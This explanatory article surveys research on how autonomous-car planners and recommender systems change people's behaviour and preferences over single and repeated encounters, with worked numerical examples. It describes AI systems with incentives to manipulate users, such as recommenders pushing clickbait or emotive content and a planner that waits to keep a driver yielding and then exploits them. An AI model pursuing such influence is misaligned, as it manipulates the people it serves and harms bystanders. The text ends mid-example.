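# Short-term and long-term influence of AI systems on people, and why planners miss the difference

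## What it means for a machine to influence a person now and later

An artificial intelligence (AI) system that acts around people can change what they do in the moment. It can also change how they behave, or what they want, long after the interaction ends. Many planning methods account only for the immediate effect, and researchers disagree about what to do about the lasting one. Two examples, a car and a recommender, illustrate most of the issues.

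An autonomous car that has to change lanes in dense traffic can edge toward the next lane, so that the driver there brakes and a gap opens. In *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, Sadigh (2020) uses this manoeuvre to argue that a car can plan around drivers' responses. The self-driving industry commonly assumes instead that human drivers are something like moving obstacles. The braking is an example of *short-term influence*, which is a person's reaction to the system within the present encounter. An *encounter* is one bounded interaction, such as a single merge.

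If the same commuter meets the same kind of car every morning, then after several merges they may accelerate to get past it or shut it out, as Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) suggest in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*. This is *long-term influence*, a change in how a person will respond, or in what they want, that lasts beyond the present encounter. Its direction is hard to guess in advance. Sagheb and colleagues also describe a driver who becomes more defensive around a car that cuts in, while Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, describe a car so predictably cautious that drivers stop letting it in.

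The other example is a recommender system, a program that picks which posts, videos or products to show a user. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, model it as a loop. The system shows a list of items, the user picks one, and the user's internal state, including their preferences, changes before the next list appears. The click is a reaction within the encounter, here a session with the feed, but the change in internal state can last after the session ends. For example, a user might click on one video about a political scandal and, after a winter of such videos, find ordinary news dull.

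### Actions, response rules and preferences

A system can change a person's actions, response rules or preferences. An *action* is a single thing the person does, such as one press of the brake or one click. A *response rule* is the pattern a person follows in responding to what the system does, such as "brake when a car cuts in". A *preference* is what the person wants or values, as distinct from what they do in a given situation. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) defines preference broadly to include any mental process, reflective or automatic, that makes someone like or dislike a thing.

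A person's actions can change while their preferences stay the same. The recommender model of Carroll and colleagues represents a user's preferences as a list of weights and an item as a list of features. The item's value to the user is the sum of each weight times the matching feature. A user with a weight of 0.8 on politics and 0.3 on sport will tend to pick politics from a mixed list. With the same weights, that user will pick sport from a list that contains only sport.

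A person's response rule can also change while their preferences stay the same, as in a driving experiment by Sagheb and colleagues. Participants encountered an autonomous car on simulated roads 36 times. They earned points for making progress along the lane, staying on the road and avoiding collisions, and the scoring stayed the same throughout. Early on, many participants yielded to the car, but by the end they yielded less and passed it more. As they gained experience with the car, they changed how they pursued the same goal.

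The participants may have cared about more than the points on the screen. Some may have come to enjoy beating the robot, and a record of who yielded cannot rule that out. The experiment shows why a change in actions does not prove a change in preferences, but it does not show that the participants' preferences stayed the same.

With recommenders, it is more tempting to infer what people want from what they do, because behaviour is most of the data the system receives. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) describes how designers train modern recommenders to predict clicks, views and other engagement, on the assumption that these signals reflect what users want. It argues that, in high volumes, these signals over-represent quick and emotional reactions. *Recommended Selves* (2026) borrows an example from Schuster and Lazar, in which a reader falls for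 headlines about how a 1990s celebrity looks today but would much rather not be the sort of person who does. A click log records the reader's clicks but not this wish, which philosophers call a second-order preference, meaning a preference about one's own preferences.

Franklin and colleagues give another reason to think that better statistics alone will not close the gap. They cite a formal result by Armstrong and Mindermann that nobody can work out from observation alone both what a person wants and how rationally the person pursues it, without first assuming something about one or the other. They also use a behavioural science model in which behaviour depends on capability and opportunity as well as motivation. For example, a user who stops watching long films may no longer enjoy them, or may have less time because of a new baby.

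Actions can also change preferences. Franklin and colleagues review evidence that people often start doing something before they come to like it, so a recommender that changes only what a user watches this month may change what the user enjoys by next year. An observer who sees a new habit therefore cannot conclude that the preference has changed, or safely assume that it won't.

### How a planner takes a person into account

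A *planner* is a method that picks actions by predicting their consequences and scoring them with a *reward function*, a formula that assigns a number to each situation. In the driving experiment just described, the car's reward at each moment was the negative of the speed of the human's car, with 10 points subtracted for a collision. The planner therefore scored well by slowing the human down without a crash.

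Near people, the consequences of an action depend on what the people do next, so the planner needs a *model of the person*: a component that takes the robot's planned actions and returns a prediction of the human's. Sagheb and colleagues put the common recipe in one line:

choose the action sequence *a* that maximises *R*(*s*₀, *a*, *g*(*s*₀, *a*))

Here *s*₀ is the starting situation, *a* is a candidate sequence of robot actions, *g*(*s*₀, *a*) is the predicted human response to that sequence, and *R* is the robot's total reward over the whole interaction. The planner predicts the response to each candidate, calculates the total reward and chooses the sequence with the highest total. It can therefore influence a driver without being explicitly programmed to. If the model predicts that merging will make the driver brake, and braking raises the total, the planner chooses to merge.

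Whether such a planner can account for a lasting effect depends heavily on *g*. In a *fixed-response model*, the response rule never changes, so the predicted driver reacts to the fortieth merge exactly as they did to the first. In a *changing-response model*, the system's own actions can change the rule.

It also depends on the *planning horizon*, which is how far ahead the planner counts consequences. If a robot and a person meet *N* times for *T* time steps each, the whole relationship lasts *H* = *N* × *T* steps. One simulation by Sagheb and colleagues had 100 highway encounters of 120 steps each, or 12,000 steps in all. A planner that treats each encounter as a separate problem counts at most 120 of those steps, so it leaves out any trouble its actions cause in later encounters.

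A *hidden state* is a fact about a person, such as strategy or mood, that the system can't sense directly and must infer from behaviour. Mun and colleagues give their simulated driver two hidden states. The first is a strategy, a set of weights on making progress and staying safe, which can shift quickly. The second is a slowly changing belief about the robot car, represented by a number between 0 (the car is assertive) and 1 (the car is defensive). The driver tends to favour progress and push on if they believe the car is defensive, and to favour safety and yield if they believe it is assertive. Because the belief affects driving only through the strategy, a single act of yielding is weak evidence about the belief. The driver may think the car is assertive, or may just be driving carefully that day.

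Recommenders can arrive at similar behaviour without an explicit planner or a hand-written model of the user. In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries actions, receives rewards, and adjusts itself to take the actions that led to more reward more often. The standard objective is again a sum of rewards up to some horizon, and for a recommender the reward is usually engagement, such as clicks. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out that when the horizon is long, a system that does well over many sessions has to capture how users change, at least implicitly. This is because the way users change is part of the environment that produces the rewards. A *short-sighted* (or *myopic*) system is one that designers train or set to count only near consequences, such as the next click.

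### Purposeful influence and the wider sense

Robotics researchers often use the word "influence" in a restricted sense. The definition that Sagheb and colleagues give starts from two baselines: the policy the robot begins with and the policy the human begins with, a policy being a rule that turns the history of the interaction into the next action. A new robot policy is influential if it meets two conditions:

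- its expected cumulative reward is higher than that of the robot's initial policy;
- the human, when interacting with it, follows a policy different from their baseline.

In one example, a robot car's task is to keep a human driver at a safe speed. The car at first plans to stay in the right lane while the human speeds along in the left. Under a new policy, the car merges into the left lane, the human switches from aggressive to defensive driving, and the car's reward rises. Both conditions hold, so the merge counts as *purposeful influence*, the term used here for this narrower idea.

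The second condition needs a loose reading. Read strictly, it would not cover a driver who has always followed the rule "brake when a car cuts in", because that driver brakes by applying an old policy to a new input. Yet Sagheb and colleagues clearly count such braking as influence, and describe planners that produce it as successful in the short term. Their definition therefore covers both a new reaction under an old rule, as when the driver brakes today, and a new rule, as when the driver has learned to accelerate instead.

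The first condition, that the robot's reward must rise, excludes more. Suppose months of merges make a commuter more aggressive toward everyone on the road without benefiting the autonomous car. By this definition, the car has not influenced the commuter. It has not influenced a driver who learns to block it either, because its reward then falls. Sagheb and colleagues would say the robot has *lost* influence, although its own behaviour caused the change. They chose this restriction deliberately because they want a quantity that a robot can optimise, and they note that not every change in a person's behaviour is purposeful or meaningful. But the restriction excludes a good part of what machines do to people.

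Influence here therefore has a wider sense: any change in a person's behaviour or preferences that a system's actions cause, whether or not anyone intended it or the system gains from it. The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues uses a similar definition. It counts as influence any departure from how the person's way of evaluating things would have developed if the system had done nothing, whether or not the system gains. This comparison can be hard to carry out. A car that does nothing stays in its lane, but a feed has to show something, so the 2022 recommender paper uses a feed of random items as a stand-in for having no recommender.

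### Incentives and side effects

A system has an *incentive to influence* a person when changing that person would raise its score, so that optimisation favours the change. A change without such an incentive still counts as influence, but it is a *side effect*.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) makes the distinction precise with a diagram of what causes what, with the system's decision at one end and its reward at the other. The system can have an "instrumental control incentive" over a feature of the person only if a causal path runs from the decision through that feature to the reward. In the paper's recommender example, posts affect the user's opinions and opinions affect clicks, so the path is complete. For instance, an emotional user may be easier to predict, so the system could get more clicks by choosing posts that stir strong emotions.

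They also show how to break the path by rewarding the system for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original opinions, instead of the clicks that the real user makes. Posts can still change the real user's opinions as a side effect, but the system has no incentive to change them because doing so no longer raises its reward. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, make the same point about their own method for cutting such paths. A system may still affect the person systematically while it pursues something else. The result is safe only if the affected feature is what they call stable, meaning that undirected influence on it is unlikely to do harm. They suggest, only as a hypothesis, that people's political beliefs may be stable in this sense.

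The same change in a person can be a side effect of a planner's actions or something the planner has an incentive to cause. If the car's planner scores only one merge, a driver's growing wariness over the following weeks is a side effect. If it scores the next hundred merges and its model allows drivers to change, the wariness raises the planner's score, which gives it an incentive to make drivers warier.

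A system that has an incentive to change people may not act on it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) lists reasons for this, including limited data and too little training. The incentive also doesn't determine which changes are acceptable. A tutoring program, for example, has an incentive to change pupils because its reward depends on their progress, but some ways of changing them could still be unacceptable.

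Researchers have drawn four conclusions about how to build such systems. Some would have the system plan only for the person's next response, while others, including Sagheb and colleagues, would have it plan for how the person changes over time. A third group would let the system plan ahead but penalise changes in the person's preferences. A fourth would deliberately limit how far ahead it plans, so that changing the person slowly brings no reward within that period.

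## Three reasons a planner does not see its later effects on a person

A planner may miss its lasting effects on a person for three reasons. Its planning horizon may end before the effect appears. Its model may assume that the person's response rule never changes. Or it may treat each encounter as a new game and carry nothing over from the last one. Many systems have all three faults, and fixing one does not fix the others.

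### The horizon ends before the effect arrives

Planners for driving look only a very short time ahead. *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues, 2018) puts the usual horizon for planning a car's detailed path at about one second, and its own detailed planner looked half a second ahead. It added a coarser planner that looked five seconds ahead, which is long enough for another driver to change lanes and let the car pass, but far too short to include the next morning's commute.

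The main obstacle is computation. The planner must consider many combinations of what the car and the driver could do, and the work grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the two vehicles. When Fisac and colleagues extended the detailed planner to look two seconds ahead and started its search from several manoeuvres, it could no longer run in real time.

Recommenders often miss their later effects because the data takes too long to arrive. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem at Spotify. Listeners may return to a podcast for months, but recommenders across the industry often learn from whether someone briefly engages with an item. Counting the days on which a listener returns over a 60-day period is closer to what the company wants, but the first complete count takes 60 days. In simulations with data on 200 podcasts,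 an algorithm that learned only from whether listeners came back the next day kept making poor choices. Algorithms that used the 60-day record eventually found the better shows.

Evaluations can also end before later effects appear. Companies usually test a change to a recommender with an A/B test, which gives each version to a randomly chosen group of users and compares the results. *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (2019) points out that a news site can raise its click rate with clickbait, but that readers may not lose trust in the recommendations until after the test ends.

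A short horizon can lead to worse results even if nobody's tastes change. *Modeling Churn in Recommender Systems with Aggregated Preferences* (2025) gives an example in which users leave after the first item they dislike. The recommender can't distinguish between two equally common types of user. One category of items pleases the first type 79% of the time and the second type 81% of the time. The other category pleases the first type 95% of the time and the second type only 10% of the time. A recommender that maximises the next response always picks the first category, because it pleases 80% of users, against 52.5% for the other.

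But the second category yields more over time, about 9.55 liked items per user compared with about 4.0 for the first. Users who like 95% of what they see stay for 19 liked items on average, which more than makes up for losing almost all the others immediately. The far-sighted recommender therefore scores higher by showing the second category, which drives away nearly half of its users.

### The model's response rule never changes

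Planning further ahead doesn't help much if the model of the person is wrong. Sagheb and colleagues note that the standard planning method could, in theory, cover any length of time, but if the model assumes that the way a person responds never changes, the extra encounters only repeat the same predicted reaction.

Existing models of drivers can be divided into two families. In the first, the driver has a known reward function and picks the best response to the car's plan. In the second, the driver has a hidden state, such as being aggressive or defensive, which the car's actions can change. The hidden-state models can represent a driver who becomes wary after a merge, but the way the car's actions change the driver is fixed. If merges have made the driver defensive so far, the model keeps predicting a defensive response even after the driver has learned to speed up instead.

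Sagheb and colleagues propose a framework in which one variable, *z*, represents the driver's current strategy, and another, φ, represents the rules by which that strategy changes. Earlier methods leave φ out or hold it constant. One of their simulated drivers normally responds to the robot car, but becomes more assertive if the car has merged in front in more than three of the last six encounters. After a crash, the driver goes back to responding. A planner without φ can't represent this switch, so nothing in its model makes a fourth merge worse than a third.

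Every model has to hold some pattern fixed. Sagheb and colleagues let the rules change, but they use a further, fixed rule for how those rules change. A planner can predict the changes that the robot's actions cause only if the fixed part of its model allows for them.

Fisac and colleagues tested whether a longer horizon could make up for a wrong model. Their two-second planner assumed that the human driver already knew the car's plan and would adapt to it. It still failed to complete an overtaking manoeuvre. They then tried it behind a simulated driver who drove at a slow, constant speed. At every step the planner predicted that this driver would accelerate as hard as possible for the next second, so the car approached, braked abruptly and stayed behind. The planner mispredicted a reaction within one encounter, but the same reasoning applies to changes over many encounters.

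A longer horizon can make a planner's results worse. Many planners use a *discount factor*, a number γ below 1 that gives each further step less weight. The effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ) steps, so a factor of 0.9 gives ten steps. *POMRL* (2022), which builds on work by Jiang and colleagues, describes how the best horizon for planning grows as the model becomes more accurate. When there is too little data for a good model, a horizon shorter than the one that ultimately matters can give better results. A designer with a crude model of drivers therefore can't assume that looking further ahead will help.

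### Each encounter starts from nothing

A planner may also discard what happened in earlier encounters. In the experiment by Sagheb and colleagues described earlier, the car treated each of the 36 encounters as a separate leader–follower game, in which the car moves first and the driver responds. The car began each encounter with the same model of the driver, regardless of what the participant had done in previous ones.

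A person's strategy and beliefs can carry over from one interaction to the next. This is easy to miss because the physical situation often does start again. In a simulation by Mun and colleagues, the cars returned to their starting positions for each of 20 merges, but the simulated driver's strategy and belief about the robot persisted. A leader–follower planner that modeled the driver as unchanging secured the merge at first, then did worse as the driver became more aggressive.

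Even a planner with a long horizon can miss its later effects on a person if it keeps no memory of that person's past. In the Spotify work, the reward covers 60 days, but the mathematical model gives each day a separate group of users, and no user appears in two groups. The model can represent that a podcast brings listeners back for weeks, but not that recommending it today changes how the same listener responds to the next recommendation. This is a reasonable simplification for Zhang and colleagues' problem of finding good shows among new releases, and they distinguish their approach from other work that does follow delayed effects on the same user.

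### Ten encounters with the same driver

An invented example separates the three faults. A car meets the same driver ten times, and each time it either pushes in or waits. The driver yields at first. While the driver yields, pushing in earns the car 3 points and waiting earns 1. After each push, the driver switches permanently to contesting with probability 0.3. Once the driver contests, pushing in earns −5 and waiting earns 0.

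Here are four planners, with the total each one predicts at the start and the average total it actually gets:

| Planner | What it leaves out | Predicted total | What it does | Average total |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| Looks one encounter ahead and tracks the driver's mood | Later encounters | 3 | Pushes until the driver contests, then waits | 9.7 |
| Looks ten ahead and tracks the mood, but assumes moods never change | The effect of pushing on the driver | 30 | The same | 9.7 |
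| Looks ten ahead, but assumes a yielding driver every time | The effect of pushing on the driver, and what happened before | 30 | Always pushes | −24.1 |
| Looks ten ahead, tracks the mood and models the change | Anything after the tenth encounter | 13.6 | Waits six times, then pushes while the driver yields | 13.6 |

If the car pushes whenever the driver is yielding, the driver is certain to be yielding at the first encounter, has a 0.7 chance of still yielding at the second, a 0.49 chance at the third, and so on. The expected number of encounters with a yielding driver is the sum of these:

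1 + 0.7 + 0.7² + … + 0.7⁹ = (1 − 0.7¹⁰) / 0.3 ≈ 3.24

At 3 points each, that gives about 9.7. In the remaining 6.76 encounters, the driver contests. A planner that tracks the driver's mood waits in these and earns nothing. The planner that always pushes loses 5 points in each, about 33.8 in all, and ends with −24.1.

The planner that models the change has to weigh the immediate gain against what it might lose. Let *V* be the expected value of the encounters that remain after this one if the driver is still yielding. Once the driver is contesting, the best the car can do is wait, so the remaining encounters are worth 0. The two choices are therefore worth:

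- push: 3 + 0.7*V*
- wait: 1 + *V*

Pushing is better only if the 2 extra points it gains now exceed 0.3*V*, the probability of losing the driver's cooperation times the value of that cooperation. That means *V* must be less than 2/0.3, or about 6.7.

Working backwards from the end shows when *V* crosses the threshold. With one encounter left, the car should push and earn 3. With two left, pushing is worth 3 + 0.7 × 3 = 5.1. With three left it is worth 6.57, and with four left about 7.60. At the seventh encounter, the three still to come are worth 6.57, just below the threshold, so the car pushes. At the sixth, the four still to come are worth 7.60, above the threshold, so the car waits. It also waits at every earlier encounter, because the encounters still to come are worth even more. Six waits earn 6 points and the last four encounters earn 7.60 on average, for a total of 13.6.

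The table also shows the effect of fixing only some of the faults. A planner with all three looks one encounter ahead, assumes the driver never changes, and starts each encounter assuming the driver is yielding. It always pushes and gets a total of −24.1. Lengthening its horizon alone changes nothing, and neither does only modeling how the driver changes. Doing both raises the total to about 6.3. The planner then waits six times, but because it still starts each encounter assuming the driver is yielding, it pushes in all of the last four, even after the driver has turned. Tracking the driver's mood alone raises the total to 9.7, and adding just one of the other two fixes leaves it there. The planner reaches 13.6 only with all three fixes.

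A slightly longer horizon would not be enough either. A planner that always looked only four encounters ahead would push from the start, because the next three encounters are worth just under the threshold. One that looked five ahead would do as well as one that looked ten ahead. Designers who tried horizons of two, three and four encounters would find no benefit and might wrongly conclude that the long-term effect didn't matter.

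The result depends on how likely the driver is to turn. If the probability is 0.1 instead of 0.3, the threshold rises to 20, but the nine encounters after the first are worth only about 18.4. Even the far-sighted planner therefore pushes from the start and gets about 19.5, the same as the planner that looks one encounter ahead. These two planners do equally well at any probability below about 0.115. The planner that always assumes a yielding driver still does badly, averaging about 2.1, because it keeps pushing after the driver has turned.

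A planner that misses its effect on the driver can't avoid the harm, as the two planners that predict 30 points show, but it can't exploit the effect either. The far-sighted planner exploits it by waiting six times to keep the driver willing to yield, then pushing the last four times, when it has few later points to lose. By the end, the probability that the driver has turned contesting is about 76%, compared with 97% for the planners that push from the start. The reward function counts only the car's points, so nothing in it discourages the last four pushes, even though they leave whoever meets that driver next worse off.

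The rule also suggests how a planner with a short horizon could account for later encounters. If the designer subtracted 0.3*V* from the score for each push against a yielding driver, a planner that looked only one encounter ahead would make the same choices as the far-sighted one. Fisac and colleagues do something similar on a scale of seconds. Their half-second planner adds the coarser planner's estimate of how well things will go afterwards. Mun and colleagues compared planners that all looked five seconds ahead in encounters lasting 75 seconds. When they rewarded the leader–follower planner for keeping the driver uncertain about whether the car would yield, the planner kept the simulated driver yielding in most trials. In each case, the designer has to put a value on what happens beyond the planner's horizon, and a wrong value will distort the planner's choices.

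### Clickbait and useful items

A recommender that chooses between clickbait and useful items faces a similar decision. Clickbait earns more clicks now, but each piece may reduce the user's trust, and a user who trusts the system less clicks less on everything. A system will show clickbait if it counts only the next click, or if it counts a year of clicks but assumes the user's habits never change. A system that keeps no record of each user between sessions will keep showing clickbait to people who have already stopped trusting it. A system that accounts for all of this should show clickbait only when the extra clicks outweigh the expected loss from later sessions.

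*Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments* (Mladenov, Meshi and colleagues, 2019) studies a version of this problem with two kinds of item, "Chocolate" and "Kale". Chocolate gets more immediate engagement than Kale, but it lowers the user's satisfaction, while Kale raises it. Satisfaction is a hidden number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the engagement either item gets. Kale is the better choice when satisfaction is low. Above a certain level, Chocolate is better, because its immediate advantage is larger and more Kale adds little to satisfaction that is already high. The best policy is therefore to offer Kale until satisfaction is high enough and then offer Chocolate, even without a last session like the car's tenth encounter.

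The calculation is much harder for a recommender than for the car in the example. A single push has a 0.3 chance of changing the driver, whereas a single recommendation may have almost no detectable effect. Mladenov and colleagues estimate that a recommender's influence on a user can extend over 10,000 to 100,000 steps. In their model, the long-term values of the two items are close at every level of satisfaction, and when they add noise to the system's estimate of satisfaction, the learned values become almost indistinguishable at most levels. A recommender with a long horizon, a changing-response model and a memory of each user could therefore still fail to identify the better item. Retraining on users' later behaviour can also lengthen a system's horizon without anyone choosing to do so.

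The lasting change may also be in what users want rather than how much they trust the system. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) models a recommender that affects clicks in the short term and interests in the long term. The system never recommends harmful content, but users can find it elsewhere, and their interests affect how likely they are to do so. Maximising the click rate alone can shift those interests towards harmful content. If the reward counts only clicks on recommended items, planning further ahead won't make the system avoid this shift unless the shift also reduces those clicks.

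## The case for planning on the person's next response

A planner that considers only the current encounter can still drive much better than one that ignores people's reactions. It scores each plan based on how it predicts people will react, and it replans constantly.

The older approach is a pipeline in which one component predicts where nearby cars will go, and the planner then treats those paths as fixed and looks for a way around them. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) describes a simple version of the prediction, which assumes that each driver will keep their current speed. In the earlier formula, the predicted response would be *g*(*s*₀) instead of *g*(*s*₀, *a*), because it doesn't depend on the car's plan.

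This works badly in dense traffic. If the predicted paths leave no gap, the planner finds no way through, even when a driver would make room for a car that started to move over. Roboticists call this the "frozen robot" problem. Fisac and colleagues note that such pipelines can be too cautious and sometimes unsafe.

### The car leads and the driver follows

*Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) made the prediction of a human driver's actions depend on the car's plan. Sadigh's doctoral thesis, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), presents the same work at length and begins with a game between two players, the car and the driver. Each has a reward function that the other doesn't know, and each can try to influence the other.

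Solving that game would mean finding a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies in which neither player could do better by changing only their own. Finding one takes too much computation even when the players choose from a short list of actions, and Sadigh knew of no method that handled continuous steering and acceleration. A game can also have several equilibria, with no obvious way to choose among them. And people don't compute equilibria when they change lanes.

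The thesis therefore reduces the problem to a leader–follower game, also called a Stackelberg game. The car commits to a plan *a*, and the driver picks the best response *b* to it. If *R*_H is the driver's total reward and *R* is the car's, the planner solves two problems, one inside the other:

- the driver's response *g*(*s*₀, *a*) is the *b* that maximises *R*_H(*s*₀, *a*, *b*);
- the car chooses the *a* that maximises *R*(*s*₀, *a*, *g*(*s*₀, *a*)).

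An invented example shows what the inner problem adds. Let *a* be how far the car nudges into the next lane, and *b* how hard the driver there brakes. The driver's reward is *ab* − *b*², so braking is worth more the further the car has moved over, but hard braking is unpleasant. The driver's best response is *b* = *a*/2. The car's reward is 3*b* − *a*², so it gains from the gap that braking opens and loses reward by leaving its lane. A planner that treats *b* as fixed stays in its lane, because moving over would only lower its reward. A planner that substitutes *a*/2 for *b* maximizes 1.5*a* − *a*² and nudges over by 0.75.

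In real traffic, the difficulty is finding out how the driver's response changes with the car's plan, because the response is itself the result of an optimisation. Solving the driver's problem afresh for every small adjustment would take too long. Sadigh uses a shortcut called implicit differentiation. At the driver's best response, the slope of the driver's reward is zero, and it must still be zero after a slight change in the car's plan. This gives

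∂*g*/∂*a* = −(∂²*R*_H/∂*b*²)⁻¹ × ∂²*R*_H/∂*b*∂*a*

In the example, the unmixed second derivative is −2 and the mixed one is 1, so the formula gives ½, as it should. In the actual planner, *a* and *b* are sequences of steering and acceleration, and the derivatives are matrices. The planner uses the result to improve its plan step by step until no small change helps, though a very different plan might be better.

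The planner makes a plan for only a short period ahead, carries out the first step and then replans, a method called model predictive control. The short window keeps the computation close to real time. It also makes the leader–follower assumption easier to believe, since a driver can plausibly guess what a car will do over a very short period. If the driver doesn't brake as predicted, the next plan at least starts from where the two cars actually are.

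### Learning what the driver wants

The inner problem needs a reward function for the driver. Sadigh builds it as a weighted sum of features: distance from the edges of the road, distance from the middle of the lane, speed relative to the limit, heading, and distance from other cars. The weights come from *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers from a person's behavior a reward function that would explain it.

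The method assumes that people usually, but not always, choose well. The probability of a trajectory is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its reward, so one extra point of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. The algorithm then searches for the weights that make the recorded driving most probable. The recordings came from one person, who drove in a simulator among autonomous cars that followed precomputed routes. The planner used that person's weights for everyone.

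### What the car did and how ten people reacted

With this model of the driver, Sadigh and colleagues' planner produced some recognisable manoeuvres. It merged in front of a driver, who then slowed down. It straddled two lanes so that the driver behind would move to a third. At an intersection, it backed up slightly, and the other driver went first. These manoeuvres scored well because the planner predicted how the driver would respond, and nobody had programmed them as signals.

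In the experiments, however, the researchers specified the effect they wanted. In the control condition, the car's reward covered ordinary aims such as avoiding collisions and keeping up speed. In the experimental condition, they added a term for what the human should do, such as drive slowly or move left, and the planner worked out by itself how to bring that about. The thesis also describes simulations in which the car's only added task was to reach its destination quickly.

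Ten people took part in the user study, all with at least two years of driving experience. They drove with a steering wheel and pedals in a simple two-dimensional simulator. All three tests found the intended effect:

| What the car's extra reward favoured | What the participants did | Test result |
|---|---|---|
| The human driving slowly | Drove more slowly than in the control condition | *F*(1, 160) = 228.54, *p* < 0.0001 |
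| The human moving left, or moving right | Moved further in the rewarded direction | *F*(2, 227) = 55.58, *p* < 0.0001 |
| The human crossing the intersection first | Went first more often | χ²(1, 129) = 106.41, *p* < 0.0001 |

These statistics show that chance is a very unlikely explanation for the differences, but they don't give the size of the effects. The participants slowed down when the car merged, but their speeds didn't match those of a simulated driver who followed the model perfectly. The planner therefore didn't need an accurate model to have an effect, at least with ten people in a simulator, where a crash has no real consequences. The tests compare conditions and don't measure whether anyone reacted differently by the last trial.

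A later extension, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), addressed the weakness of using one person's weights for everybody. The car estimated what kind of driver it was facing and chose actions that would improve the estimate. Suppose the car starts with a 50% probability that a driver is attentive, and its model predicts that when the car nudges toward the driver's lane, an attentive driver brakes 90% of the time and a distracted one 20% of the time. If the driver brakes, the probability that they are attentive rises to 82%. If not, it falls to 11%. If the car had stayed in its lane, it would have learned little, because both kinds of driver would probably have carried on as before.

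The planner's reward therefore combines its usual aims with a bonus for reducing its uncertainty about the driver. In simulations and a user study, this identified drivers significantly better than passive observation did. Sadigh's 2020 overview illustrates why this matters with a car that, if it senses that the driver is distracted, doesn't merge in front of them.

Treating the driver's style as a hidden state makes the planner more flexible, but in the thesis this state stays the same whatever the car does. The planner can therefore infer that a driver is aggressive but can't represent the car's behavior making the driver aggressive.

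### When the driver doesn't foresee the plan

Fisac and colleagues object that this approach treats the human as a pure follower. The pipeline had the car accommodate the human's fixed path, and the leader–follower planner reverses the roles. It assumes that the driver treats the car's future path as settled and never tries to influence it. It also assumes that the driver can see or exactly predict that path, which is hardly realistic beyond a very short time. A car that relies on this may pull out because its planner confidently predicts that a driver will make way, when the driver has no idea what the car is about to do.

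*Courteous Autonomous Cars* likewise warns that cars are becoming more aggressive as planners draw on game theory. It proposes a formal way to build courtesy into planning, and reports that courtesy also helps explain how people drive in NGSIM, a dataset of real traffic. Fisac and colleagues agree that a designer can restrain the car through its reward function, for instance by penalising it for making other vehicles manoeuvre abruptly. But such a penalty doesn't correct a false prediction about what a human driver knows.

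They kept the detailed planner for the first half second, where the assumption does little harm, and used a different game for the seconds that follow. In this *strategic* game, the driver doesn't need to know the car's whole plan. At each step, the driver responds to the current situation and the car's current move, taking into account how the car will react next. The model allows for mistakes by making better responses more likely but not certain.

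The detailed, or *tactical*, planner looks ahead 5 steps of 0.1 seconds and the strategic game covers 10 steps of 0.5 seconds. A final term in the tactical planner's score connects them:

*R* = *r*₀ + *r*₁ + … + *r*₅ + *V*(*ŝ*₅)

Each *r* is the reward at one tactical step, and *ŝ*₅ is a simplified description of the situation at the end of the tactical plan. *V*, the terminal value, is the highest expected total reward from that point in the strategic game. A plan that leaves the car behind a slow driver can score well for half a second, but its terminal value will be low.

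This simplification makes it possible to compute *V*. A full description of two cars takes eight numbers, but the strategic game uses at most four: how far one car is ahead of the other, the difference in their speeds, and each car's position across the road. Fisac and colleagues divided these into a grid of 75 × 12 × 12 × 21 cells, or 226,800 situations, and worked backwards from the last step, as in the example of the ten encounters. They stored the results in a table, so the car only had to look up the answer while driving.

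They compared the tactical and combined planners on a simulated two-lane highway, with a simulated human driver who could accurately predict the car's movement for the next half second. When the car started ahead of the human in the other lane, both planners merged, but the combined planner merged faster. When the car started behind, both planners passed the human, but only the combined planner merged.

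The planners differed most when the car started behind the human in the same lane. The tactical planner sped up, then braked and stayed behind the human. One version of the combined planner assumed that the human would stay in the left lane, so it moved right, passed at up to 39.94 metres per second, almost 5 above its target speed, and returned to the left lane. Another version allowed for the human changing lanes. It began by driving up close behind, because it predicted that the human might then move over. If the human did not, it overtook on the right.

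The simulations support the objection about the pure follower. When Fisac and colleagues put the influence term ∂*g*/∂*a* back into the tactical planner, the car tried to merge before it had passed the human, and crashed. In other situations the term made no difference, and since it takes a lot of computation, they left it out. The simulations don't show how often the planner would succeed with real people, who, unlike simulated drivers, can be annoyed by tailgating and whose reactions might be less orderly.

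The planner's behavior also depended on a single parameter in the strategic game, which sets how reliably the human picks the better response. The car overtook when the parameter was 1, but below 0.3 it stayed behind because a less predictable driver made a collision more likely. Designers who doubt their model of people can therefore lower this parameter instead of going back to treating people as obstacles.

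The strategic game that Fisac and colleagues call "long-horizon" leaves out everything after its five seconds, and the human's reward function does not change during the game. *V* would be the same even if the tailgated driver became more hostile to autonomous cars.

### Strategies that shift between encounters

Some methods carry information over from one encounter to the next. Xie and colleagues (2020) developed LILI (Learning and Influencing Latent Intent), and Parekh and colleagues (2022) followed it with RILI (Robustly Influencing Latent Intent). In both, the robot learns a compact representation of the other party's hidden strategy and of how that strategy changes between encounters. It can then choose actions partly for the strategy they will lead the other party to use in the next encounter.

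Suppose a hospital robot and a nurse meet at the same blind corner every morning, and each has to choose a side of the corridor before seeing the other. The robot earns 2 points for passing on the window side and 1 for the wall side, but 0 if the nurse is on the same side. The nurse takes the window side on the first morning and, after that, whichever side the robot left free the day before.

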